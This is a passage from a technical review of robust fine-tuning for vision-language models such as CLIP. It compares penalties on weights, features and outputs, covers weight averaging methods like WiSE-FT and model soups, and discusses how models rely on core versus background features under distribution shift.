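Keeping more of the change lowers the error bound in covered directions and raises it in the others. However, the second term assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights in uncovered directions. Gradient descent on this one-layer model does not change them, because every update is a combination of training inputs. Projection would then reduce accuracy on familiar data without protecting anything. The argument requires a model with a separate head, as in the distortion example, where changing the head also changes predictions for unseen inputs.

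*Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) presents a cheaper successor, FTP, and a different justification. Let $\Delta h(x)$ be the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained models' outputs for input $x$. If this difference has Lipschitz constant $L_d$, then for any two inputs

$$\lVert \Delta h(x) - \Delta h(x') \rVert \le L_d\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

For a linear layer with weights $W$ and pre-trained weights $W_0$, $L_d$ is the size of $W - W_0$, so projecting each row of $W$ towards its pre-trained value limits $L_d$. If the fine-tuned and pre-trained models agree on one image, they then cannot disagree much on a nearby one. This guarantee is of little use for a photograph and a sketch of the same object, because their pixels differ greatly. Combining the limits of many layers also usually gives a loose bound for the whole model.

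Another option is to limit how many weights change. Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) propose SAFT (Sparse Adaptation for Fine-Tuning), which averages the gradient of the task loss over the training data before fine-tuning. It then trains only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest average gradients and freezes the rest. The selected parameters can move any distance.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. SAFT reached 72.7% on ImageNet and an average of 61.3% on four variants (all but ObjectNet), compared with 71.6% and 56.2% for standard fine-tuning. LoRA, which trained a similar number of parameters without selecting them by gradient, averaged 60.5% on the variants. Most of SAFT's gain on the variants therefore seems to come from training few parameters rather than from how it selects them. SAFT selects parameters using only the ID loss,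 so if the background predicts the label in the training data, it can select weights that respond to the background.

### Limits on the features

A model's weights matter only through what it computes, which is the case for measuring distance in features instead. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, do this with LDIFS, short for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space:

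$$R_{\text{LDIFS}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the fine-tuning images, and $\Phi$ joins the internal representations from several layers into one vector. Using only the last layer did not effectively prevent forgetting. LDIFS lets the weights move any distance, provided the features of these images stay close to the original ones.

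Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of ten datasets. After each run, they trained linear probes on other datasets and compared their accuracy with that of probes on the original model. Probe accuracy is a better measure of lost features than zero-shot accuracy, which can also drop when embeddings become misaligned. The table gives averages over the ten runs and the results of fine-tuning on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which caused the most forgetting. All three methods start from the zero-shot head.

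| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuned task, % | Change on other datasets, points | Change after fine-tuning on SVHN, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 | −11.1 |
| L2-SP | 90.8 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| LDIFS | 92.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

LDIFS almost eliminated forgetting without lowering accuracy on the new task. Applying the penalty only to satellite images from EuroSAT also kept the features of everyday objects and traffic signs in other datasets close to the originals. This is good evidence that a penalty on the fine-tuning images can preserve the features of very different images.

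Keeping accuracy on other tasks does not guarantee robustness on the new one, as the replay experiment of Andreassen and colleagues showed. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness of LDIFS by fine-tuning on ImageNet. Compared with standard fine-tuning, LDIFS raised average OOD accuracy from 54.1% to 60.5% with ViT-B/16, but only from 41.6% to 41.7% with a CLIP ResNet-50, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

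### Limits on the outputs

Knowledge distillation, the simplest penalty on outputs, trains the fine-tuned model to match the pre-trained model's class probabilities as well as the labels. It constrains only the distinctions between the task's own classes. Two methods use CLIP's text encoder to constrain more than these distinctions.

CAR-FT, from *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), preserves the model's ability to recognise the context of an image, such as its background or viewpoint. It uses text prompts for a list of contexts to build a second zero-shot classifier, which gives each image a probability distribution $p_{\mathrm{ctx}}$ over the contexts. The penalty is

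$$R_{\text{CAR-FT}}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)\ \Vert\ p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(x;\theta)\,\right]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Features that do not affect the context probabilities can change freely. CAR-FT thus deliberately protects information that does not define the classes, and someone has to know the relevant contexts in advance, which *Dual Risk Minimization* counts as a significant limitation.

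Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, replace the list of contexts with meaningless text. Each training step draws 80 random sequences of eight tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary. Lipsum-FT then penalises changes in the image's similarity to each sequence:

$$R_{\text{Lipsum}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\langle G(t_m), F_\theta(x)\rangle - \langle G(t_m), F_{\theta_0}(x)\rangle\right)^2$$

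Here $F_\theta(x)$ is the image embedding, $G(t_m)$ is the embedding of random text $t_m$, and $M = 80$. Let $\delta = F_\theta(x) - F_{\theta_0}(x)$ be the change in the image embedding. The average penalty over random texts is then $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top C\,\delta$, where $C$ is the average of $G(t)G(t)^\top$. Lipsum-FT is therefore a weighted penalty on changes to the final features. It penalizes changes most along directions where the text embeddings have large components, and does not penalize changes perpendicular to all of them.

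Nam and colleagues compared these methods with CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD column averages four variants, leaving out ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet, % | OOD average, % |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Knowledge distillation | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| Equal-weight penalty on final features | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| CAR-FT | 83.2 | 59.4 |
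| TPGM | 83.0 | 61.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 62.7 |

Lipsum-FT gained 5.6 points over standard fine-tuning and three points over an equal-weight penalty on the same features, which supports allowing some features to change. TPGM came close to Lipsum-FT, but its ImageNet score is somewhat inflated because the researchers learned its radii on the same images they used to compute that score. Lipsum-FT also cut the average calibration error on the four variants from 0.13 to 0.06.

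Lipsum-FT's random texts may matter less than its name suggests. On ImageNet-A, Lipsum-FT scored 6.2 points higher than CAR-FT. Changing only CAR-FT's loss from KL divergence to a squared difference gained 5.5 points, and changing only its texts to random ones gained 4.7. The squared difference preserves the scores themselves, whereas KL divergence preserves only the probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every score.

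Nam and colleagues also found that standard fine-tuning changed the features of OOD images as much as those of ID images, and on DomainNet it changed them more. This conflicts with the distortion theory, in which ID features change while OOD features stay fixed. It also means a penalty has to control feature changes on images it isn't computed on.

CaRot, the full method of Oh and colleagues, uses a moving reference, the averaged model (or teacher) from its self-distillation. If the teacher's weights are $\bar\theta$, the update and the penalty are

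$$\bar\theta \leftarrow a\,\bar\theta + (1-a)\,\theta, \qquad R_{\text{CaRot}}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p_{\bar\theta}\ \Vert\ p_{\theta}\,\right]$$

Here $p$ stands for the probabilities of matching images to captions and captions to images within the batch, and $a$ is slightly below 1. A further term discourages redundant features. The self-distillation penalty slows change but does not limit how far the model can eventually move from the pre-trained one. With $a = 0.9999$, for example, the original weights would make up only 0.7% of the teacher after 50,000 steps. Stronger self-distillation improved OOD accuracy and calibration but worsened both on ID data.

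Yuan and colleagues argue that closeness matters most on inputs unlike the training data. Their function-space regulariser, FRR-FT, therefore measures outputs on altered copies $\tilde x_i$ of the training images, made with RandAugment, a tool that applies random image transformations:

$$R_{\text{FRR}}(\theta) = \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(\tilde x_i) - f_{\theta_0}(\tilde x_i)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left[f_\theta(x_i)\ \Vert\ f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\right]$$

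The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the outputs on altered images close to the original model's, and the $\lambda_2$ term makes the fine-tuned model treat an image and its altered copy alike. Neither term constrains the model on images that don't resemble the altered ones. This is a serious gap because robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicts robustness to natural shifts.

Even so, the reported results on ImageNet are strong. With ViT-B/16, FRR-FT raised OOD accuracy from 54.1% to 63.0% and ID accuracy from 81.3% to 83.3%. With ResNet-50, it was the only fine-tuning method in the comparison that beat the zero-shot model's OOD accuracy, by 46.3% to 43.6%. Preserving the original model accounts for only part of the gain. With ViT-B/32, the $\lambda_2$ term alone, which does not refer to that model, raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, and both terms together reached 52.2%.

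### Different scores for the same method

Published scores for these penalties vary more between studies than between methods. All the results below are ID / OOD accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues include ObjectNet in their OOD average, so differences from the baseline are more comparable across studies than the scores themselves.

| Method | Study | Standard fine-tuning | With the penalty |
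|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Goyal and colleagues | 81.4 / 54.8 | 81.6 / 57.9 |
| L2-SP | Nam and colleagues | 82.8 / 57.1 | 82.9 / 57.3 |
| L2-SP | Yuan and colleagues | 81.3 / 54.1 | 75.5 / 62.4 |
| Lipsum-FT | Nam and colleagues | 82.8 / 57.1 | 83.3 / 62.7 |
| Lipsum-FT | Yuan and colleagues | 81.3 / 54.1 | 81.4 / 54.6 |

L2-SP gained 0.2 OOD points in one study and 8.3 in another. Penalty strength, $\lambda$, probably explains much of this difference. A weak penalty gives nearly the standard fine-tuned model, while a strong one keeps more of the zero-shot model's robustness but lowers ID accuracy, as in the results of Yuan and colleagues. A single pair of scores for L2-SP therefore reflects the choice of $\lambda$ as much as the method. Comparing methods at equal ID accuracy, over a range of penalty strengths, would be fairer.

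The disagreement over Lipsum-FT is harder to explain, because ID accuracy barely changed in either study. Yuan and colleagues used three times the peak learning rate that Nam and colleagues did, and a penalty tuned for one rate may be too weak at another. CaRot's results are more consistent. Yuan and colleagues found that it gained 2.6 points over FLYP, and Oh and colleagues had found that adding self-distillation to the contrastive loss gained 2.9 points.

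Baselines differ even more on iWildCam. With ViT-B/16, Yuan and colleagues report an OOD macro F1 of 22.3 for standard fine-tuning and 39.3 for FRR-FT, a gain of 17 points. But Goyal and colleagues reached 35.0 with standard fine-tuning of the same model, only 4.3 points below FRR-FT. *Dual Risk Minimization* lists the same L2-SP scores as Goyal and colleagues, but it reuses some published results, so the match is not an independent replication.

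### Preserving features without selecting them

*Dual Risk Minimization* criticises these methods for not specifying which pre-trained features to preserve. The formulas support this criticism, since each penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself, or with its own outputs on altered images, and none contains a term for what defines a class. Suppose CLIP's features for a camera-trap photograph encode both the animal's markings and the forest behind it. LDIFS penalises a given change in either equally. If the pre-trained model already associates the species with forest, the penalty also makes that association harder to unlearn.

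Some of the methods are selective in other ways. TPGM and SAFT use labelled data to decide where the network may change, and Lipsum-FT favours features linked to text. But selecting with labels from familiar cameras favours any feature that helps predict those labels, whether it is the background or an animal's markings, and the random text in Lipsum-FT can relate to either.

Not selecting what to preserve is also a practical advantage, because none of these methods needs class descriptions or domain labels, and only CAR-FT needs a list of contexts. Such information can be hard to supply. For FMoW, *Dual Risk Minimization* reports that it was difficult to describe the defining look of a land-use class in one short sentence. The penalties also add little training time, about 1% for L2-SP and 20% for the output penalties in the experiments of Nam and colleagues.

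Non-core features can also be worth keeping. The background may be the best evidence when an animal is barely visible, and a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 150 bird species and tested it on 50 others. Accuracy on those 50 fell from 52.5% for zero-shot CLIP to 33.6% after standard fine-tuning, but only to 48.5% with Lipsum-FT. A method that kept only the features defining the 150 training species could have discarded those that identify the other 50.

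## Why does averaging the original and fine-tuned weights restore robustness?

A penalty's strength $\lambda$ has to be set before training, and each new value needs another run. Weight averaging leaves fine-tuning unchanged and combines the original and fine-tuned parameters afterwards. With CLIP on ImageNet's variants, the combined model is more accurate than either the original or the fine-tuned model. The best-supported explanation is that the two models make different mistakes. Accuracy also stays high along the straight line between their weights, which explains why averaging doesn't break the network but doesn't account for the improvement.

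### WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model, with weights $\theta_0$, in the usual way to get weights $\theta_1$.
2. Replace every weight with a mixture of its old and new values:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

This is the zero-shot model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. Trying another $\alpha$ requires no training, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. The table gives accuracies in percent for CLIP ViT-L/14@336.

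| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats both the original and fine-tuned models on all six test sets, but it recovers more accuracy than effective robustness. Measured against the logit trend of Andreassen and colleagues, its effective robustness on V2 is 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model.

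Wortsman and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the stopping point and the strength of an L2-SP penalty with the smaller ViT-B/16. None of these matched the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy they got by varying $\alpha$. The only other method that did was keeping a running average of the weights during training, which is also a form of weight averaging.

Averaging also helps on WILDS, where the zero-shot model is so weak that it seems to have little to contribute.

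| Dataset | Zero-shot, ID / OOD | Fine-tuned, ID / OOD | Averaged, α = 0.5, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 28.0 / 23.8 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 73.0 / 49.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 |

The OOD score rises by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam. On iWildCam the ID score rises too, by 3.7 points, so part of the OOD gain comes from the classifier being better overall. The gap between the ID and OOD scores still narrows on both datasets.

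### Averaging a head and averaging a network

If fine-tuning changes only the linear head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Let $g(x)$ be the frozen features, and let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be the zero-shot and trained heads. Then

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1$$

The averaged classifier therefore combines the predictions of several models, and such ensembles are often more accurate than their members. With ViT-L/14@336 and $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging the heads raised mean OOD accuracy from the linear probe's 72.6% to 75.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

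This equality fails for a whole network, because its layers multiply one another's weights. Suppose a model computes $v \times b \times x$ from a single number $x$. It outputs $x$ both when $v = b = 1$ and when $v = b = -1$. Averaging those two sets of weights gives $v = b = 0$, so the averaged model always outputs zero. Averaging two large networks trained from different random starts fails in much the same way, and the result does no better than an untrained network.

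Fine-tuning avoids this because the fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights. If the weights change so little that the output is a linear function of them along the path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, averaging the weights again gives the same result as averaging the outputs. In practice, this linearity holds only approximately.

### Different mistakes

Wortsman and colleagues studied what each model contributes when only the linear head is trained. They measured how often the zero-shot and trained heads disagree while one of them is right. This happened more often than it did between two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet, so the zero-shot and trained heads had more errors that averaging could correct.

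Each classifier was also more confident on the data where it did better, with confidence measured as the margin between the highest and second-highest class scores. The trained head had larger margins on ImageNet, and the zero-shot head had larger margins under shift. Suppose the zero-shot head scores "lighthouse" 3 points above "castle" for a sketch, and the trained head scores "castle" 1 point above "lighthouse". Averaging the scores puts "lighthouse" ahead by 1 point. When the two heads disagreed, the averaged prediction more often matched the zero-shot head on every shifted set except V2, and more often matched the trained head on ImageNet.

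The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from averaging the outputs of two models that share no weights. Wortsman and colleagues combined zero-shot CLIP with an EfficientNet-B6, an image network that other researchers had trained separately. The combination had a mean OOD accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 62.3% for the EfficientNet alone and 73.3% for CLIP alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than the EfficientNet's.

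The averaged model can classify an image correctly when both the original and fine-tuned models get it wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found many such images in all five ImageNet variants. They illustrate this with a brown dog on grass. One model associates grass with cows and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other associates brown fur with camels and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The averaged scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog scores highest.

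Their theory generalises this example. Suppose each model uses two core features and three spurious ones, none of them shared, and each spurious feature independently points to a given wrong class with probability 0.3. All three must point to that class to outweigh one model's core features, which happens 2.7% of the time. Averaging the models keeps all six spurious features but dilutes the influence of each, so at least five must point to that class to outweigh the four core features, which happens 1.1% of the time.

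Lin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, whose colours matched the digit during training but often not at test time. At one level of shift, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% alone and 78.6% when combined. With only one misleading colour, combining them hardly helped, because both networks had learned it.

Feature distortion explains the improvement less well. In the earlier one-feature example with a starting head of 1, the original model predicts 0.71 for the unseen input, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.80, and the correct value is 1. The averaged model predicts 0.75, which is better than the original but worse than the fine-tuned model. Here, averaging undoes part of the distortion but also part of the head's improvement.

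### The straight path between the models

On ImageNet and all five variants, Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy along the path never fell below a straight line drawn between the two parents' accuracies:

$$\mathrm{acc}(\theta_\alpha) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_1)$$

This resembles linear mode connectivity, an earlier finding that two networks fine-tuned from the same start are joined by a straight path of low error. Linear mode connectivity makes averaging possible, but if the error were constant along the path, the inequality would still hold and averaging would bring no gain.

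Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, connect the path to the ensemble explanation. For two models, they approximate the difference in loss between averaging weights and averaging outputs as

$$L_{\text{weights}} - L_{\text{outputs}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right)$$

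Here $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$, the variance is over classes drawn from the averaged model's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ rescales the scores to calibrate that model. The first term favours weight averaging if the loss is convex along the path. The second always favours output averaging, but it is small if the models are similar or the averaged model is confident. When both terms are small, weight averaging gives about the same benefit as an ensemble but requires running only one model. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate, where the weights had moved too far.

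Averaging the two models' outputs gives similar results to averaging their weights. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) compared the two methods on ViT-B/16 in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. Mean OOD accuracy was 53.7% after fine-tuning, 60.2% with averaged outputs and 60.6% with averaged weights. Most of the gain therefore does not require averaging weights. Lin and colleagues attribute the small remaining advantage to features that both models have learned. These count twice as much as a feature that only one model uses when outputs are averaged, and four times as much when weights are averaged. This helps if the shared features are mostly core ones. How the shape of the path between the two sets of weights relates to accuracy under shift is otherwise unexplained.

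### Choosing α without OOD data

The method does not determine $\alpha$. The usual approach, picking the value with the best ID accuracy, gives too much weight to the fine-tuned model. The table shows this for four models, using Wortsman and colleagues' results at $\alpha$ intervals of 0.05.

| Model | Best α on ImageNet | Mean OOD accuracy there | Best α under shift | Mean OOD accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
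| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.65–0.75 | 59.8–61.4 | 0.40 | 63.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 0.60–0.70 | 74.9–76.0 | 0.35 | 77.4 |
| ALIGN | 0.90–0.95 | 75.6–76.2 | 0.45–0.55 | 78.4 |
| BASIC-L | 0.50–0.80 | 80.4–83.4 | 0.10–0.20 | 85.0 |

Choosing $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy gives OOD accuracy 1.4 to 4.6 points below the best achievable, though the resulting model is still more robust than the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing else is known, and this comes within half a point of the best OOD accuracy for both CLIP models. It is a worse choice for ALIGN, which scores 1.9 points lower on ImageNet than with fine-tuning, and for BASIC-L, which scores 83.4% under shift, below its zero-shot accuracy of 84.1%.

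Data from several related settings can help in choosing the mixing coefficient $\alpha$. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) averages the weights of a fine-tuned object detector with the original weights to recover its ability to name objects outside the fine-tuning vocabulary. When $\alpha$ was chosen using all but one experimental setting, averaging always produced a gain on the remaining setting, within 0.25 points of the gain from the best $\alpha$ in hindsight. Averaging the stored normalisation statistics along with the trained parameters recovered more than averaging the trained parameters alone.

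### Soups, stocks and mixing by example

Model soups average the weights of several fine-tuned models, rather than those of one fine-tuned model and its original. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup starts with the best model and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping it only if accuracy on held-out in-distribution images does not fall.

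| Model | ImageNet, % | Mean of the five shifts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Averaged outputs of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |

Model soups improve accuracy by averaging the weights of models already trained during a hyperparameter search, but anyone without those models has to train them. Unlike ordinary ensembles, soups do little to improve calibration.

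Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, get by with two fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times with different random seeds and found that the weights lay at almost equal distances from their common centre. Moving towards the centre by averaging more models improved accuracy, from 46.4% under shift for one model to 48.9% for all 50. Model Stock estimates the point nearest the centre from the two fine-tuned models and the original. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' changes in a layer, and $\theta_{12}$ is the mean of their weights, the merged layer is

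$$\theta = t\,\theta_{12} + (1-t)\,\theta_0, \qquad t = \frac{2\cos\varphi}{1+\cos\varphi}$$

At an angle of 60 degrees, $t$ is 2/3. At 90 degrees, the two runs' weight changes have no direction in common, so $t$ is 0 and the layer returns to its original weights. This sets a separate coefficient for each layer without any validation data. With ViT-L/14, the method reached 87.8% on ImageNet and 74.9% under shift. However, the rule measures how similar the runs' weight changes are, and two runs on the same photographs can learn the same spurious feature.

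Zhu and colleagues vary the mixture from image to image. Their variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF) collects the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. For a new image, it measures the distance $d(x)$ to that collection in the fine-tuned model's feature space and mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight

$$\omega(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}$$

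where ID validation data determine $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.84 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.30 at the maximum distance of 2. Every prediction requires running both models.

On ViT-B/16, VRF reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.8% under shift, compared with 82.5% and 60.6% for the VRF paper's weight-averaging baseline. VRF's advantage under shift may come from the baseline's $\alpha$. Wortsman and colleagues started from an almost equally accurate fine-tuned model and got 82.4% and 61.9% with plain weight averaging at $\alpha = 0.6$.

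Averaging also works better when the fine-tuned model is less overconfident, because overconfidence gives its errors too much influence on the average. Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's average confidence on ImageNet-A was above 70%, while its accuracy was 37%. They fine-tuned with softened labels and blended images, then averaged the weights as usual. OOD accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. For this model, plain averaging reached at most 63.5% OOD accuracy at any $\alpha$.

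### When averaging fails

Averaging can fail when the models are too far apart, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. In *Model soups*, high learning rates could create a barrier of high error between two fine-tuned models. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) used Model Stock's rule to merge all 2,415 pairs from 70 of the soup models. Many merged models were worse than the better parent on both ID and OOD data, and the pairs that improved on both had similar weight changes.

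The 2026 result seems to contradict *Model soups*, where averaging helped more when the weight changes pointed in different directions. But that study compared each merged model with the mean accuracy of its parents, which is easier to beat. The 2026 result also partly reflects Model Stock's rule, which pulls dissimilar pairs back towards the original weights and so removes some of what they learned in fine-tuning.

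A smooth path between models does not guarantee that averaging them improves robustness, either. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained networks on different wavelength bands of satellite images. The barriers between the networks were close to zero, yet the interpolated models lost up to 15% in accuracy on data containing both bands, with larger losses when the bands were further apart. In language reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that values of $\alpha$ below 0.75 substantially worsened both source and target performance.

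Averaging may also add little to a model that has already kept its robustness in another way. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) replace parts of training images with patches from other images and train the model to keep CLIP's original features for the altered images. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of zero-shot CLIP hardly improved the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

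### One coefficient for every change

The WiSE-FT formula is equivalent to $\theta_\alpha = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$, so it scales every change from fine-tuning by the same factor, $\alpha$. Suppose a linear classifier scores a species by its markings and its background. The original weights are 1 and 0, and fine-tuning changes them to 2 and 3, so the averaged weights are $1+\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. If the background in a new photograph suggests the wrong species, the score is $(1+\alpha) - 3\alpha = 1 - 2\alpha$, which is positive only when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Any such value also discards more than half of what the model learned about the markings during fine-tuning.

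Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues relax this restriction with MonoSoup, which splits each layer's change into large and small components and gives each group its own coefficient. On the least robust of the 70 models, it raised OOD accuracy from 36.7% to 42.8%, and on the most robust one from 50.7% to 50.9%. Deleting the small components lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. But MonoSoup sorts changes by size, and in the species example the larger change is to the background.

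## Which pre-trained features are robust, and can a method tell them apart?

Some of CLIP's pre-trained features represent what defines a class, and others represent the surroundings where it usually appears. Penalties and weight averaging keep both kinds. Several newer methods are designed to favour the defining features by using class descriptions, lists of distracting words or edited images. On the ImageNet variants, they have gained only 0.1 to 0.4 points over closely matched methods without this selection. The gains look larger on tests where the background changes, but few such comparisons exist and each has a weakness.

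### Core features, non-core features and noise

*Dual Risk Minimization* uses a simple causal model of where images and labels come from:

$$X = h_X(X_c, X_n, \varepsilon), \qquad Y = h_Y(X_c)$$

The image $X$ depends on core features $X_c$, non-core features $X_n$ and noise $\varepsilon$, while the label $Y$ depends only on the core features. In a photo of an animal, body shape and markings are core features, and the background is a non-core feature. The functions that determine $X$ and $Y$, and the distribution of the noise, are assumed to be the same in every domain. Domains can differ in how often particular core and non-core features occur together. For example, snow predicts skis because people ski on snow, but a new domain can weaken or reverse that association without changing how the label depends on the core features.

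A classifier that used only core features would therefore be unaffected by changes in background, but it would also ignore useful evidence. Suppose a classifier detects skis in photographs, half of which contain them. If the view is clear, shape alone gives the right answer 10 times out of 11. If the view is obstructed, shape gives no information. In training, snow appears in 96% of photographs with skis and 4% of those without, so seeing snow multiplies the odds of skis by 24. Seeing a clear ski shape multiplies them by only 10. If the two cues are otherwise independent, a classifier that uses both will predict skis exactly when snow is present, even when the shape indicates otherwise. Its accuracy then equals the share of photographs in which the presence or absence of snow matches the label.

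| Where the photographs come from | Snow matches the label | Clear view: both cues | Clear view: shape only | Obstructed view: both cues | Obstructed view: shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same places as in training | 96% | 96% | 91% | 96% | 50% |
| Mixed travel photographs | 70% | 70% | 91% | 70% | 50% |
| Ski shops and snowy streets | 20% | 20% | 91% | 20% | 50% |

On the training distribution, using snow raises accuracy whether the view of the skis is clear or obstructed, so minimising the average loss favours it. On the travel photographs, ignoring snow raises accuracy by 21 points for clear views and lowers it by 20 for obstructed ones, so the best rule there would use snow only when the skis are hard to see. In the ski shops, ignoring snow is better in both cases.

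### Does CLIP respond to the object or to its surroundings?

*Dual Risk Minimization* tested this with Hard ImageNet, 19,097 images from 15 ImageNet classes with strong misleading cues. The researchers erased either the background or the object and measured how similar the original CLIP's image embedding was to two kinds of text. The default prompt names the class, as in "An image of balance beam." The concept description names only visible defining features, here a long, thin piece of wood or metal raised off the ground.

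| Text | Whole image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.347 | 0.239 (−31.1%) | 0.341 (−1.9%) |
| Concept description | 0.266 | 0.239 (−10.3%) | 0.118 (−55.6%) |

Removing the object from an image hardly affects the image's similarity to the default prompt. In one photograph of a balance beam, erasing the beam raised the similarity from 0.367 to 0.395. Similarity to the concept descriptions shows the opposite pattern, although both rows use the same image embeddings. The embeddings evidently contain information about the object, and the wording of the text determines how much that information affects the score.

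These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary images. The dataset's classes have unusually strong background cues, and erasing part of a photograph produces an image unlike most in CLIP's pre-training data. Classification also depends on how similarities compare across classes, so the prediction stays the same if removing the background lowers the similarity to every class equally.

Classification results on Waterbirds avoid this last problem. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with separate land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. In *StarFT*, zero-shot CLIP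 ViT-B/16 scored 25.9% on its worst combination of bird and background.

CounterAnimal tests for the same weakness in unedited photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) divide iNaturalist photographs of 45 animal classes into a group with common backgrounds and a group with plausible but unusual ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives the example of polar bears on grass. CLIP models with various architectures and pre-training data did notably worse on the unusual group, while the change had little effect on models trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against spurious features, though they found that larger models and better pre-training data helped.

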